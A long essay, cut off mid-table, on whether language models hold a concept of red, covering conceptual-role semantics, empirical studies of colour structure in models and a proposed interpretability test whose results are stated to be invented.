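Philosophers call this view conceptual-role semantics. It holds that a concept's meaning is its role in thinking, which consists of what leads a thinker to use the concept and what the thinker then concludes or does. Gilbert Harman and Ned Block developed the view in the 1970s and 1980s. Harman counted perception and action as parts of the role, so both seeing a tomato and braking at a traffic light would help make a thought be about red. Block limited the role to what happens inside the head and treated reference to things in the world as a second factor in meaning.

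In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) illustrate the view with Block's example of the equation *f* = *ma*. The equation relates force, mass and acceleration to one another without defining any of them separately. Most people understand it even though they can say little about what mass ultimately is.

Piantadosi and Hill reply to a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in which an octopus eavesdrops on two people on land until it can use their words correctly. The octopus still couldn't pick out a coconut, so Bender and Koller conclude that it lacks the meaning of "coconut". Piantadosi and Hill answer that many meaningful words, such as "perpetual motion machine", refer to nothing. Even a postage stamp could be made of clear glass or be larger than a house. It would still be a stamp, roughly because someone pays for it and attaches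 it to a letter to have the letter delivered.

The stamp example suits the theory because what counts as a stamp depends on what people do with it, whereas no custom could make a green tomato red. Piantadosi and Hill allow for such differences by treating reference as an optional part of a concept's role that matters for some concepts and not for others. They also accept that the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, such as what one looks like.

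They think language models can learn roles from text because people's concepts shaped the text, just as an astronomer can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity shaped those movements. Whether a particular model has learned the right roles depends on how its internal states relate to one another, which can't be determined from its architecture or training data.

### Does a role need an occupant?

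In chess, some object has to be the queen. A concept's role may not need an object of its own, as a standard way of describing colours shows. The CIELAB system gives each colour three numbers: its lightness, its position between green and red, and its position between blue and yellow. Its designers wanted the distance between two colours to match how different they look. These are approximate values for four standard screen colours:

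| Colour | Lightness | Green to red | Blue to yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 53 | 80 | 67 |
| Orange | 75 | 24 | 79 |
| Green | 88 | −86 | 83 |
| Blue | 32 | 79 | −108 |

The distance from red to orange is √(22² + 56² + 12²), or about 61. The distance to green is 170 and to blue 176, so red is in the right place among the other colours.

A network could carry these three numbers in three components, and none of them would be dedicated to red. The component that comes closest has a value of 80 for red and 79 for blue. The pattern (53, 80, 67) across all three would still fill red's role. That pattern is a vehicle, so the relational view keeps internal representations and removes only the need for a component dedicated to red.

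The state that fills a concept's role may also involve far more than three components. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) cites research on BERT that found information spread across the entire model, although more abstract concepts seemed to appear in later layers. The relational view is compatible with this as long as the model can be in its state for red without being in its state for orange. If the two states always occurred together, they couldn't lead to different conclusions, so they couldn't have different roles.

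Ellie Pavlick, who co-wrote the tests on made-up classes described earlier, wants a more definite structure. In a 2024 Quanta Magazine interview, *Does AI Know What an Apple Is?*, she says she is looking for "something that I can grab within the neural network". It could be a set of weights, an operation on them or a geometric pattern, but it has to play a causal role, connecting some inputs to some outputs and not others. Her example is a vector that retrieves capital cities. Adding it to a question about France produces "Paris", and adding it to one about Poland produces "Warsaw".

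That vector represents a relation, not any country or city. A network could therefore have a distinct component for a relation such as "lighter than" without having one for any single colour.

Experiments on colour usually measure how similar a model's activity for one colour is to its activity for another. This is simpler than measuring a colour's role, which consists of its effects on later layers. Colours with similar activity often have similar effects, but the similarity is only indirect evidence of those effects.

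### Can a model learn the arrangement of colours from text?

Early evidence came from Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*. They used 330 colour samples, each named by 51 people, and kept the 18 most common names. They gave each name an average position in the CIELAB colour space, then recorded the activity it produced in BERT and two similar models when it appeared in sentences such as "the skirt is red".

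If a model has learned the arrangement, colours that are close in CIELAB should produce similar activity. The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. When the colour words appeared in sentences, the best layers of BERT and ELECTRA scored between 0.23 and 0.26, which means the two rankings agreed on roughly 62% of comparisons. The match was no longer significant when the researchers shuffled the colours.

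An older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers scored 0.23, and counts of neighbouring words scored up to 0.17, so much of this modest match seems to come from which words occur near each other. Warm colours fitted better than cool ones, and colour words that often occur in set combinations fitted worse.

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a model could apply its knowledge of the arrangement. Computers specify a colour with a code that gives its amounts of red, green and blue light, so pure red is (255, 0, 0). The researchers gave GPT-3 the codes and names of six basic colours and of 57 others from one region of the colour range, then asked it to name codes from other regions.

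Tables of these codes are common on the web, so GPT-3 might have memorised them. To rule this out, Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole range of colours, which paired each name with the wrong code but kept the distances between colours the same. They also tried assigning the codes at random. GPT-3's three answers included a correct name 34% of the time with the true codes, 36% with the rotated ones and 13% with the random ones. The much smaller GPT-2 models did little better with true codes than with random ones.

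Yetman concludes that the model had learned a representation of the structure of colour space. A simpler strategy could explain part of the result. The examples always included blue, and "blue" counted as a correct answer for "navy blue", so GPT-3 could get credit by repeating the name of the nearest code in its examples. This would work equally well after a rotation. But copying can't be the whole explanation, because Patel and Pavlick report the same pattern, with lower scores, when only the complete name counted.

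*Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023), by Kawakita and colleagues, makes a stricter comparison between people's colour judgements and those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The 426 people, all with typical colour vision, had judged pairs from a set of 93 colours by how different the two colours looked. The models rated the same pairs from the colours' codes.

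An algorithm then matched each model's 93 colours to the human ones using only the ratings, without colour labels. It got 85 right for GPT-4 and 11 for GPT-3.5, where chance would give one. GPT-4's ratings can't have come from simple distances between the codes, because using those distances for the matching got only five colours right.

The human ratings correlated almost as strongly with distances in CIELAB (0.71) as with GPT-4's ratings (0.77), but CIELAB matched only four colours. A correlation can therefore be high when broad groups, such as reds and blues, are placed correctly but the colours within each group are not.

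These ratings are GPT-4's written output, and they don't show how it represents colours internally. GPT-4 may also have learned from images, so its success isn't clearly due to text.

Two studies from 2026 examined the internal activity of open models. In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra (2026) gave colour codes to four models with roughly three to eight billion parameters and mapped the activity at each layer. In the early-to-middle layers, the colours formed a circle much like the human colour wheel. The circle was fragmented in earlier layers and broke down in later ones, though in one model it partly recovered before fading again.

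The codes themselves may have helped to produce the circle. For the code #9B081A, the models' descriptions included "dark red" and "maroon", but also "60% red, 3% green, 10% blue", which is almost exactly what the code specifies. A model that can do this conversion can get the colour's coordinates from the code, so it doesn't need to infer them from what people have written about red things such as tomatoes and blood.

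*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) used people's descriptions of colours instead. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models' activity matched CIELAB at only 0 to 0.2. The match between languages was closer, at 0.15 to 0.7. Both matches were closest in the early or middle layers.

The low scores may be partly due to the descriptions. Some were as plain as "dark green", but others were as fanciful as "garden's darkest night", which many people would find hard to interpret. CIELAB is also an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, since it made only four correct matches out of 93. The study tested models with two to nine billion parameters, and the large difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 suggests that bigger models might do better.

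Simple classifiers could still identify colour categories with 96.7% accuracy from the layers that best matched CIELAB. A model can therefore distinguish red from other colours very well without placing the colours at the distances people perceive. This is awkward for the view that a state means red because of the perceptual arrangement, but less so for a theory that also counts relations to blood, fire engines and danger.

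Training on images doesn't simply produce the perceptual arrangement either. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that hues form a distorted circle in models that process both images and text. Hues that English speakers call "green" are bunched together, so color words seem to have altered how the models arrange colors they receive as images.

### Colour without sight

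People who have been blind from birth also learn about colour largely through language. In a 2019 study by Judy Kim and colleagues, blind adults found it much harder than sighted adults to sort animals by colour. In a 2021 study, blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that a stop sign is red, but both groups reasoned about colour in similar ways. For example, both inferred that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to share a colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations.

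This supports a relational view of at least part of the concept. Someone can know what colour is for, what depends on it and which kinds of things have a typical colour without having seen colour. A person who doesn't know that stop signs are red lacks one of the relations that the theory counts as part of the concept. Blind people can also touch and hear, and they live among sighted people, so their abilities don't show what text alone could provide.

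Language models have a similar weakness. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" to Llama 3 70B and had it supply the word. With 24 examples, it gave the expected word 89% of the time. The researchers then used the model's activity for each description as its representation of the concept.

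Those representations sorted objects into categories such as animals and food with 91% accuracy. They were less accurate at predicting which of three pictured objects people would choose as the odd one out. They predicted 52% of choices correctly, compared with 33% for guessing and a ceiling of about 68%, which reflects how much people agree with one another. Errors were most common when people seemed to have chosen by colour or texture.

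Part of that gap may come from the task, because people saw photographs while the model had only general descriptions. A general description of an apple doesn't specify whether the one in the photograph was red or green. But Xu and colleagues also found that the model's representations explained activity in the brain's early visual areas less well than representations based on human similarity judgements did. They suggest that some visual information is hard to learn from language or missing from it.

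Adding images to a model's training doesn't reliably improve its knowledge of sensory properties. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) tested models on contrasts between these properties and found that models trained on images did no better than the text-only models they were built from, and sometimes did worse. BERT, which was trained only on text, had the best score, 72%.

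### Red and green exchanged

Even perfectly capturing the relations between colours might not determine which colour a state represents. In the seventeenth century, John Locke imagined that violets might produce in one person the idea that marigolds produce in another, with no difference in how the two speak. His example concerns experience, but a similar problem arises for meaning.

Reversing the sign of every number in the "green to red" column of the four-colour table moves red to where a green would be, but keeps all the distances between colours the same. A system that stored the reversed numbers would therefore have the same pattern of similarities. If similarity alone gave its states their content, nothing would make one state mean red and another green.

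The exchange has to include every colour, because if only red and green traded places, the distance from "red" to orange would rise from 61 to 111 and the swap would be detectable. Orange would also have to trade places with a yellowish green, purple with a bluish green, and so on around the circle.

Real colours don't quite allow this. Reversed red has a lightness of 53, but the screen's pure green has a lightness of 88. No ordinary screen can display reversed blue. The matching experiment with GPT-4 also suggests that human colour judgements are not symmetrical. The algorithm matched 85 colours correctly without labels, but if the mirror image had fitted equally well, nothing would have favoured the correct version.

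Relations to other concepts lower the symmetry further, because red is the colour of blood and green is the colour of grass. But on the relational view, the content of "blood" and "grass" must also come from their relations. If "blood" and "grass" could be exchanged along with the colours, the new relations wouldn't distinguish red from green.

Something similar happens in logic. Piantadosi and Hill point out that a symbol means AND only if it combines in the right way with the symbols for true and false. AND gives "true" only when both inputs are true, while OR gives "false" only when both inputs are false. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" throughout turns the table for AND into the table for OR. The symbols' relations to one another are unchanged, so something else has to determine what each symbol means, such as the fact that people assert what they take to be true.

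GPT-3's results with rotated codes likewise suggest that the model had learned how colours are related, but they also show that those relations can be attached to the wrong colours without any loss of performance. Defenders can reply that the examples were instructions to use the words in a new way, and that people can follow such instructions too. That is true, but then something besides the relations, in this case the examples, had to fix which colour "red" named.

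Harman's and Block's versions of the theory allow for this extra factor. Harman can appeal to the perceptions that lead to thoughts about red, and Block can add a causal account of reference or one based on functions acquired in training. But relations between concepts are then only part of what determines meaning.

### If every relation counts

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised a different objection in *Holism* (1992). If all of a concept's relations contribute to its meaning, someone who believes that Mars looks red has a different concept of red from someone who has never heard of Mars. No two people have exactly the same beliefs, so no two people would share a concept. They couldn't disagree about whether Mars is red, because they would mean different things by "red".

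A defender could count only some relations, such as red's being a colour, as part of the concept of red, and treat the rest as part of a person's conception of it. But this needs a principled way to separate the two, and many philosophers, following W. V. Quine, doubt that there is one.

Fodor and Lepore added that roles don't combine the way meanings do. Someone may believe that red cars are driven faster than other cars without believing anything similar about red things or about cars. That belief is part of the role of "red car" but doesn't come from the roles of "red" and "car", even though the meaning of the phrase comes from the meanings of those two words.

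In reply to the worry about sharing, Paul Churchland argued that people need only similar concepts, not identical ones. He pictured concepts as positions in a space with one dimension for each neuron's activity. Fodor and Lepore objected that two positions can be compared only in a space with the same dimensions, and no two brains have the same neurons. Churchland then proposed comparing the distances between concepts in one brain with the distances between concepts in another. He drew on work by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, who trained small networks to classify colours from inputs coded in different ways. The networks' units didn't correspond, but the distances between colours in one network were strongly correlated with those in another.

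Churchland's answer to the objection about dimensions is convincing, and the experiments on language models depend on the same method. Xu and colleagues used it to compare how Llama 3 arranged concepts when given different sets of examples. The arrangement formed with 24 examples correlated at 0.97 with the one formed with 120. Among 67 models, those whose arrangements matched Llama 3's more closely tended to do better on tests of language and reasoning.

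That stability was within a single task. *Conceptual coherence for concrete categories in humans*, a post on LessWrong, discusses a 2023 study by Suresh and colleagues that compared answers across tasks, using the names of tools, reptiles and amphibians. People's answers fitted one underlying arrangement whichever task they did, but those of the language models of the time did not. If newer models have the same problem, "red" may not occupy a single place in a model.

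It is harder for Churchland to say how similar two arrangements have to be. Kawakita and colleagues also had ratings from 257 people with red–green colour blindness. When the algorithm matched these to the ratings of people with typical vision, it got only 7 of the 93 colours right, far fewer than for GPT-4. Yet colour-blind people talk and reason about red, know that blood is red, and know that they confuse red with green. Similarity between colour judgements alone is therefore a poor test of who has the concept. A better test would have to include the rest of the concept's role, which again raises the problem of deciding which relations count.

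### Must some words be tied to perception?

Stevan Harnad, whose question about learning Chinese from a dictionary came up earlier, thinks relations between words can't be enough. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), written as a dialogue with GPT-4, he admits he is surprised by what ChatGPT can do but denies that it understands.

Harnad argues that definitions can pass meaning on but can't create it. Someone who can already recognise red and orange can learn "vermilion" from the description "a bright red with a little orange in it". But someone who had to learn every word from definitions would be as stuck as the learner with the Chinese dictionary. So some words must be tied directly to things through the senses and action, and the other words depend on these. Harnad applies this only to words that have referents, such as "cat", not to words such as "if".

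He would therefore require a machine to converse and also to do what people do with the things they talk about, as a robot might. Searle could run a conversational program without understanding the conversation, but he couldn't become the robot by running its program, because sensing and moving are physical processes, not just computations.

Pavlick gives more weight to internal structure. People can think about democracy without perceiving it, so she suggests that a word's meaning can be anchored in an internal representation. She extends this to colour, where she thinks a language model can have the conceptual structure without the perceptions, since which name goes with which colour is arbitrary and the relations between colours matter more.

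A colour's name is arbitrary, but a model can still be wrong about which colour it refers to. A model with red and green exchanged would have the same conceptual structure but would be wrong about which tomatoes were ripe. Harnad's case is stronger here, but it requires only a few direct ties between concepts and the world, because a fixed structure greatly reduces the number of ways to match them. If the relations left only two possibilities, the true arrangement and its mirror image, one reliable example of red would be enough to choose between them.

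Harnad's opponents can also deny that speakers must themselves connect their words to the things they refer to. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an argument by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen that people refer to the mathematician Peano or the Andromeda galaxy without any perceptual contact, because they belong to a community that uses those names. Language models learn from that community's words, so the words they produce might refer in the same way. If so, "red" in a model's output could refer to red even if the model could never pick out a red thing.

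This is plausible for reference but less so for understanding, since someone can refer to Peano while knowing nothing about him except his name. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* argues that even a theory based on inference needs some connection to the world. One rule for using "cat" is that people may point at a cat and say "this is a cat", and a system that has learned only which sentences follow from which cannot apply that rule.

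A concept still doesn't need a component of its own, because a robot could pick out red things by reading together three overlapping components like those in the table.

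## How to test a language model for the concept of red

To find out whether a language model represents red through one component, several or none, researchers would have to study what its components respond to, how the model uses them and what errors it makes. They would need a model whose weights are public, so that they could read and change its activity. Google's Gemma models would work well because Google has published sparse autoencoders for them. The results below for a test of red are invented, but the studies that explain its controls are real.

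### Choosing the texts

The texts have to separate the colour from the things that usually accompany it. Eight groups of short passages would do this:

- "Red" naming the colour ("she wore a red scarf")
- Shades of red under their own names, such as crimson and scarlet
- Red described without a colour word ("the colour of fresh blood")
- Red named in other languages
- "Red" without the colour ("in the red", "reduced", "Red Sox")
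- Neighbouring colours such as orange, pink and brown
- Red things whose colour doesn't matter ("she gave blood on Tuesday")
- Ordinary text about other subjects

Red is present in the first four groups and absent from the rest. Crimson counts as red. Researchers should settle such cases before they see any results, or they could classify crimson in whichever way makes their preferred component look better. The test includes passages about giving blood because a component for blood would otherwise be mistaken for one for red.

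Researchers should start measuring a component's activity only after the word or description is complete, because until then "red" could be the start of "reduced". They should also measure it over the same number of tokens in every passage, since a longer stretch gives the component more chances to activate.

The passages should come from several kinds of writing. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT's final layer. With questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. With Wikipedia, its top sentences described events and began with a date. With novels, its top sentences described people taking things out of pockets and bags. Across four collections of text, each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns.

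Directions chosen at random looked just as meaningful as neurons. Two annotators both found a pattern in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions and in 80% of those for neurons, but in only 14% of sets of random sentences. This is partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar activity, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection of sentences also covers only a small part of what people write, so the top sentences differ from one collection to another.

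If the test text comes from fashion articles, a component for clothing could look like one for red. Researchers can guard against this by scoring each kind of writing separately and running the same tests on some random directions.

### Finding candidates

Researchers would use half of the passages to find candidate components and set their thresholds, and the other half to score the components. They should put different descriptions of red in each half rather than split the passages at random. For example, if "the colour of fresh blood" appears in one half, the other should describe red through rubies or fire engines. At least one language should appear only in the scoring half.

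Features need to be scored on a separate half of the passages because a large search will find some that fit by chance. Suppose an autoencoder has 16,384 features, and each responds at random to half of all passages. The chance that a given feature sorts ten passages perfectly is 1 in 1,024, so about 16 features would do so by luck.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can do this kind of research, used a similar procedure to choose some of its reference features. It drew candidates from six texts about a concept and six that weren't. Candidates then had to pass a check on eight texts about the concept, eight deliberately difficult texts that weren't about it, and four neutral ones. Twenty texts are enough to discard a poor candidate but far too few to measure rare false alarms.

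Searching Neuronpedia for features labelled "red" is quick but can mislead, because some labels there have no recorded evidence to support them. *Follow the Features* (2026) looked up its four most important features there and found no record of the tokens that activated three of them. One of those three also had no label.

Even a highly rated description of a neuron can be wrong. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 neurons in GPT-2 XL whose descriptions, written by GPT-4, scored in the top 0.6% of about 300,000. The neurons responded to 64% of the test sentences that fitted their descriptions (recall), and only 50% of the sentences that activated them fitted (precision). The paper uses these two terms the other way round. One neuron, described as responding to "color-related words", responded to "violet" and "pink"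 but not to "magenta", and it also responded in a sentence about a woman opening a bakery.

The original scores missed such failures because they came from ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest responses and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". Its score will be perfect unless one of the random excerpts contains "2001", which is very unlikely. Similarly, a feature that doesn't respond to "crimson" could get a perfect score for the label "red".

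Newer feature descriptions do well on some tests. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), a language model given evidence of what activated a feature picked the right description out of ten 79.9% of the time. But the nine wrong descriptions came from other features that needn't have been related to it, and telling "red" from "legal contracts" is much easier than telling it from "orange".

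Automatic labels also tend to be too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" appears nowhere else in the data, the feature will probably get the label "Tom", and that label will pass its test. In an informal check, about half of the features examined had nearly perfect descriptions, and the other descriptions were too broad to varying degrees.

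Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, find that researchers increasingly combine several tests of a component's description. One kind of test checks whether changing the component affects the model's output as the description predicts. Feldhus and Kopf think this kind is the most rigorous, but most automated measures still capture only correlations. Researchers can therefore reasonably use a label to find a candidate component, as long as they then test it as if it had no label.

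### When a probe learns too much

A linear probe can also find a candidate, but it can succeed by memorising words. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this with ELMo, an early language model.

They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from ELMo's activity, using 45 categories. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random category and kept it the same in every sentence. Nothing about the language could help a probe with these random labels, so it had to memorise them. They called the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity (not to be confused with the selectivity of a neuron):

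| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The small network's 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represented parts of speech, because the network did almost as well on meaningless labels. A probe for red could likewise memorize that "scarlet" counts as red and "teal" doesn't, without finding anything that shades of red have in common.

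Later work criticised the method. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the random task doesn't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the random task it always has the same label, so the best possible probe just memorises each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels fell substantially when the probes were applied to a model with random weights. That accuracy therefore depends on the model as well as the probe, so selectivity can't isolate the probe's contribution.

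Both criticisms are fair, but the basic worry remains, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents random labels as a baseline for probes. For red, the split between the two halves already limits how much memorisation can raise a probe's score. Memorising "scarlet" does not help a probe with "vermilion" if that word appears only in the scoring half.

Other shortcuts need their own controls. If most of the French passages in the search half were about red, a probe could do well by detecting French. Researchers could check for this by shuffling the labels among passages that share a language and source. A probe that relied on the language would do just as well with the shuffled labels.

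### Readable features from an untrained network

Automatic descriptions scored well even for Gerasimov and colleagues' untrained copy of GPT-2, and the same problem appears in larger models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the weights of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, keeping the weights' average size and spread. They trained autoencoders on the original and randomised models, then had another language model describe the autoencoders' features and test the descriptions.

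In the largest model, the scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped. They fell almost to chance only when the researchers gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared. This suggests that the randomised versions scored above chance because a network with random weights still starts from the same numbers whenever it processes "red", so an autoencoder can find a feature for that token and another model can easily describe it.

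Features in the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, while those in the randomised models mostly kept responding to one or a few tokens at any depth. A feature for the string "red" is therefore poor evidence that training produced anything, because a randomised copy would probably contain one too. A feature that responds to "rouge" and "the colour of fresh blood" but not to "in the red" should be much harder to find in a randomised copy. Researchers should run the whole search on a randomised copy of their model and check how well its best candidate tracks the colour across different wordings.

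Another baseline randomises the autoencoder instead of the language model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept some of the autoencoder's parts at or near random values and trained the rest. These baselines scored 0.87 for how well descriptions fitted their features, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making precise changes to a model's output.

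These results show that the usual scores are too easy to achieve, not that ordinary features are meaningless. One of the strongest baselines let each direction move until its similarity to its random starting point fell to 0.8. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction of length 1 could have a learned part of length 0.6, so this nominally random baseline could still learn a good deal.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known directions, some active far more often than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs they tested accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most frequently active. Red is a rare topic in ordinary text, so an autoencoder might miss it even if the model has a clear direction for it. If no autoencoder feature passes, researchers should still try a probe.

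### Scoring two features

Suppose the search finds two features. These are their invented results on the scoring half:

| Passages | Number | A responds | B responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Red" naming the colour | 200 | 190 | 200 |
| Crimson, scarlet and other shades | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| Red described without a colour word | 200 | 130 | 4 |
| Red in other languages | 200 | 150 | 6 |
| "Red" without the colour | 200 | 20 | 190 |
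| Orange, pink and brown | 200 | 60 | 2 |
| Red things whose colour doesn't matter | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Other subjects | 10,000 | 10 | 8 |

Red is present in 700 passages. Feature A responds to 540 of them, a recall of 77%. It also responds to 110 passages where red is absent, so its precision is 540/650, or 83%. Feature B has a recall of 30% and a precision of 51%.

B detects the string "red" much better than the concept, and it is nearly exclusive to that string. It responds to 390 of the 400 passages that contain the string and to only 20 others, which gives a recall of 97.5% and a precision of 95%.

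A simple measure of invariance is the ratio of the lowest recall to the highest among the four groups about red. It is 0.68 for A (65% divided by 95%) and zero for B, which never responds to crimson or scarlet.

Averages within a group can still mislead. Suppose the 200 foreign passages include 50 in each of four languages, and A responds to 45 in French, 43 in Spanish, 38 in Chinese and 24 in Hungarian. If 22 of those 24 Hungarian passages use "piros" and only 2 use "vörös", A responds to one of Hungarian's two words for red and rarely to the other, rather than being weak in Hungarian generally.

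The precision of 83% also depends on how many passages of each kind the researchers wrote. Suppose 100,000 ordinary English passages included 400 that call something red, 50 that name a shade of red and 50 that describe red in other words. Suppose they also included 400 that use "red" without meaning the colour, 500 about neighbouring colours and 500 about red things whose colour doesn't matter. With the response rates in the table, A would respond to about 448 of the 500 passages about red and to 388 of the others. Its recall would rise to about 90%, because most mentions of red use the word, but its precision would fall to 54%.

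About a quarter of those false alarms come from passages on other subjects, although A responded to only 10 of the 10,000 it was tested on. With so few responses, the true rate could plausibly be half as high or nearly twice as high, which would put A's precision between about 49% and 57%. Either way, A isn't exclusive, since it responded to 30% of the passages about neighbouring colours.

### Removing and amplifying the feature

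To find out whether the model uses A, researchers would remove it by subtracting its direction, multiplied by its strength, from the layer's activity. The questions about red should take several forms. The model might complete "a ripe tomato is", translate "rouge", say whether a fire engine matches a stop sign, or decide whether a driver has to stop. These invented results show the share of correct answers, with 500 questions in each column:

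| Removed | Red | Orange | Blue and green | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 88% | 91% | 80% |
| A | 78% | 84% | 90% | 80% |
| B | 88% | 88% | 91% | 80% |
| A random feature, equally active | 90% | 88% | 90% | 80% |
| A and four related features | 55% | 70% | 89% | 79% |

Removing A lowers the score by 12 points on red, 4 on orange and none on other subjects, so the model uses A mainly for red. But without A, the model still answers 78% of the questions about red correctly. Removing A along with four related features lowers the score by 35 points on red and 18 on orange, which suggests that the two colours share components. Removing B lowers the score on red by 2 points, which could be chance.

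The random feature is a control, because any change to a model's activity might do damage. Huang and colleagues used a similar control in their interchange interventions, which moved neurons' activity from one prompt to another. Groups of neurons chosen for their GPT-4 descriptions worked about as well as random ones on most tasks, while groups chosen for their measured responses to the relevant words worked far better.

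They also found no task in which changing one neuron was enough to change the answer. Even in the first layer, where the effects were most concentrated, it took the best-matching 20% of neurons to produce 80% of the effect. If ablating a single component has no effect, researchers should therefore try ablating groups of different sizes, while preventing later components from compensating.

To amplify A, researchers would give the model a text about a lime and raise A to its normal strength for a tomato, since a much larger increase could affect unrelated directions. If the model then calls the lime red, A may only be promoting the word. It would be better to ask the model whether a traffic light of the lime's colour means "stop" or "go", because the answer doesn't contain "red".

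Suppose amplifying A changes 60% of the answers that would name the colour and 35% of those that depend on it without naming it, while an equally large push in a random direction changes 2% of each. A would affect what the model infers about the colour as well as its choice of word. Researchers should also check that the model can still write normally about other subjects, because a model that has become incoherent may say "red" for reasons unrelated to the concept.

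### Does the feature predict mistakes?

If A represents red, it should sometimes be active for something that isn't red, and the model should then tend to call that thing red. Researchers could provoke such mistakes with distracting descriptions, for example by placing a box the colour of a lime between two red chairs. They would record A's activity before the model answers.

Suppose the model answers 200 questions of this kind, and "red" is never the correct answer. A is active for 40 of them, and the model answers "red" to 28 of those (70%). A is inactive for the other 160, and the model answers "red" to 12 of those (7.5%).

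The number of times the passage mentions red could explain both A's activity and the mistakes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem. Its probes predicted whether a model would succeed from its internal state at some position in a text. Success was more common at some positions than at others, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes did better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones.

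For red, researchers can compare questions with the same number of distracting mentions:

| Mentions of red | Wrong when A is active | Wrong when A is inactive |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5 of 10 | 5 of 90 |
| Three | 23 of 30 | 7 of 70 |

Three mentions do make mistakes more common, but A predicts mistakes in both rows, so the number of mentions can't be the whole explanation.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that shows how often a model makes mistakes on texts that activate each feature. The tool can help researchers find features worth testing, but a high error rate doesn't show that the feature causes the errors. To check this, researchers would have to lower A's activity in the 28 cases where it was active and the model was wrong. If this corrects 17 answers, while an equal change in a random direction corrects 2, A's activity probably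 caused many of the mistakes. That would fit Harding's idea of misrepresentation, at least for the task of naming colours.

### Several explanations that all fit

Even if one component passes all these tests, others might pass them too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two internal layers of three neurons each to output "yes" when exactly one of its two inputs was on. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, meaning any part of the network that might do the whole job by itself.

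The researchers found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer. On average, each circuit could be consistently interpreted as simple logical steps in about 536 ways, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total, most of them incompatible with one another. The researchers then took two possible methods of solving the task and looked for each in the network. Both methods fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways. The fit was causal, since changing the network's activity always had the effect expected under the proposed method.

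The problem was worse in larger networks. As the internal layers grew from two neurons to five, the typical number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. Language models are trained on far more varied material, which might rule out many of these explanations, but they are also much larger. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to language models, though they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear needs to show why.

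Suppose feature A and a probe's direction both pass every test for red but overlap by only 0.4. A researcher who wants to predict the model's mistakes can use whichever predicts them better, but it is harder to determine which one is the model's representation of red, and there may be no single answer.

Researchers can still eliminate some alternatives. If A might represent warning colours instead of red, they can test it on passages about red scarves and yellow hazard signs. If it might represent ripeness, they can use passages about ripe green fruit. But these tests can exclude only the alternatives that someone has thought of, and some, such as "what people call red", may apply to exactly the same passages as "red".

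### What each result would mean

Researchers should also test relations between colours, by asking the model questions and comparing its internal activity for different colours, whether or not they find a component for red. A model could place red correctly among the other colours and connect it to blood and stop signs even if every search for such a component failed.

The tests could produce four patterns, whose interpretation differs between the main accounts of meaning. The table assumes that a thorough search found no other relevant component. In the first pattern, the model fails when a question avoids the word "red", but in the other three it answers questions about the colour well. The lack of an exclusive component is decisive only under the exclusivity claim.

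| Result | Exclusivity claim | Function acquired in training | Information and use | Role among concepts | Behaviour alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
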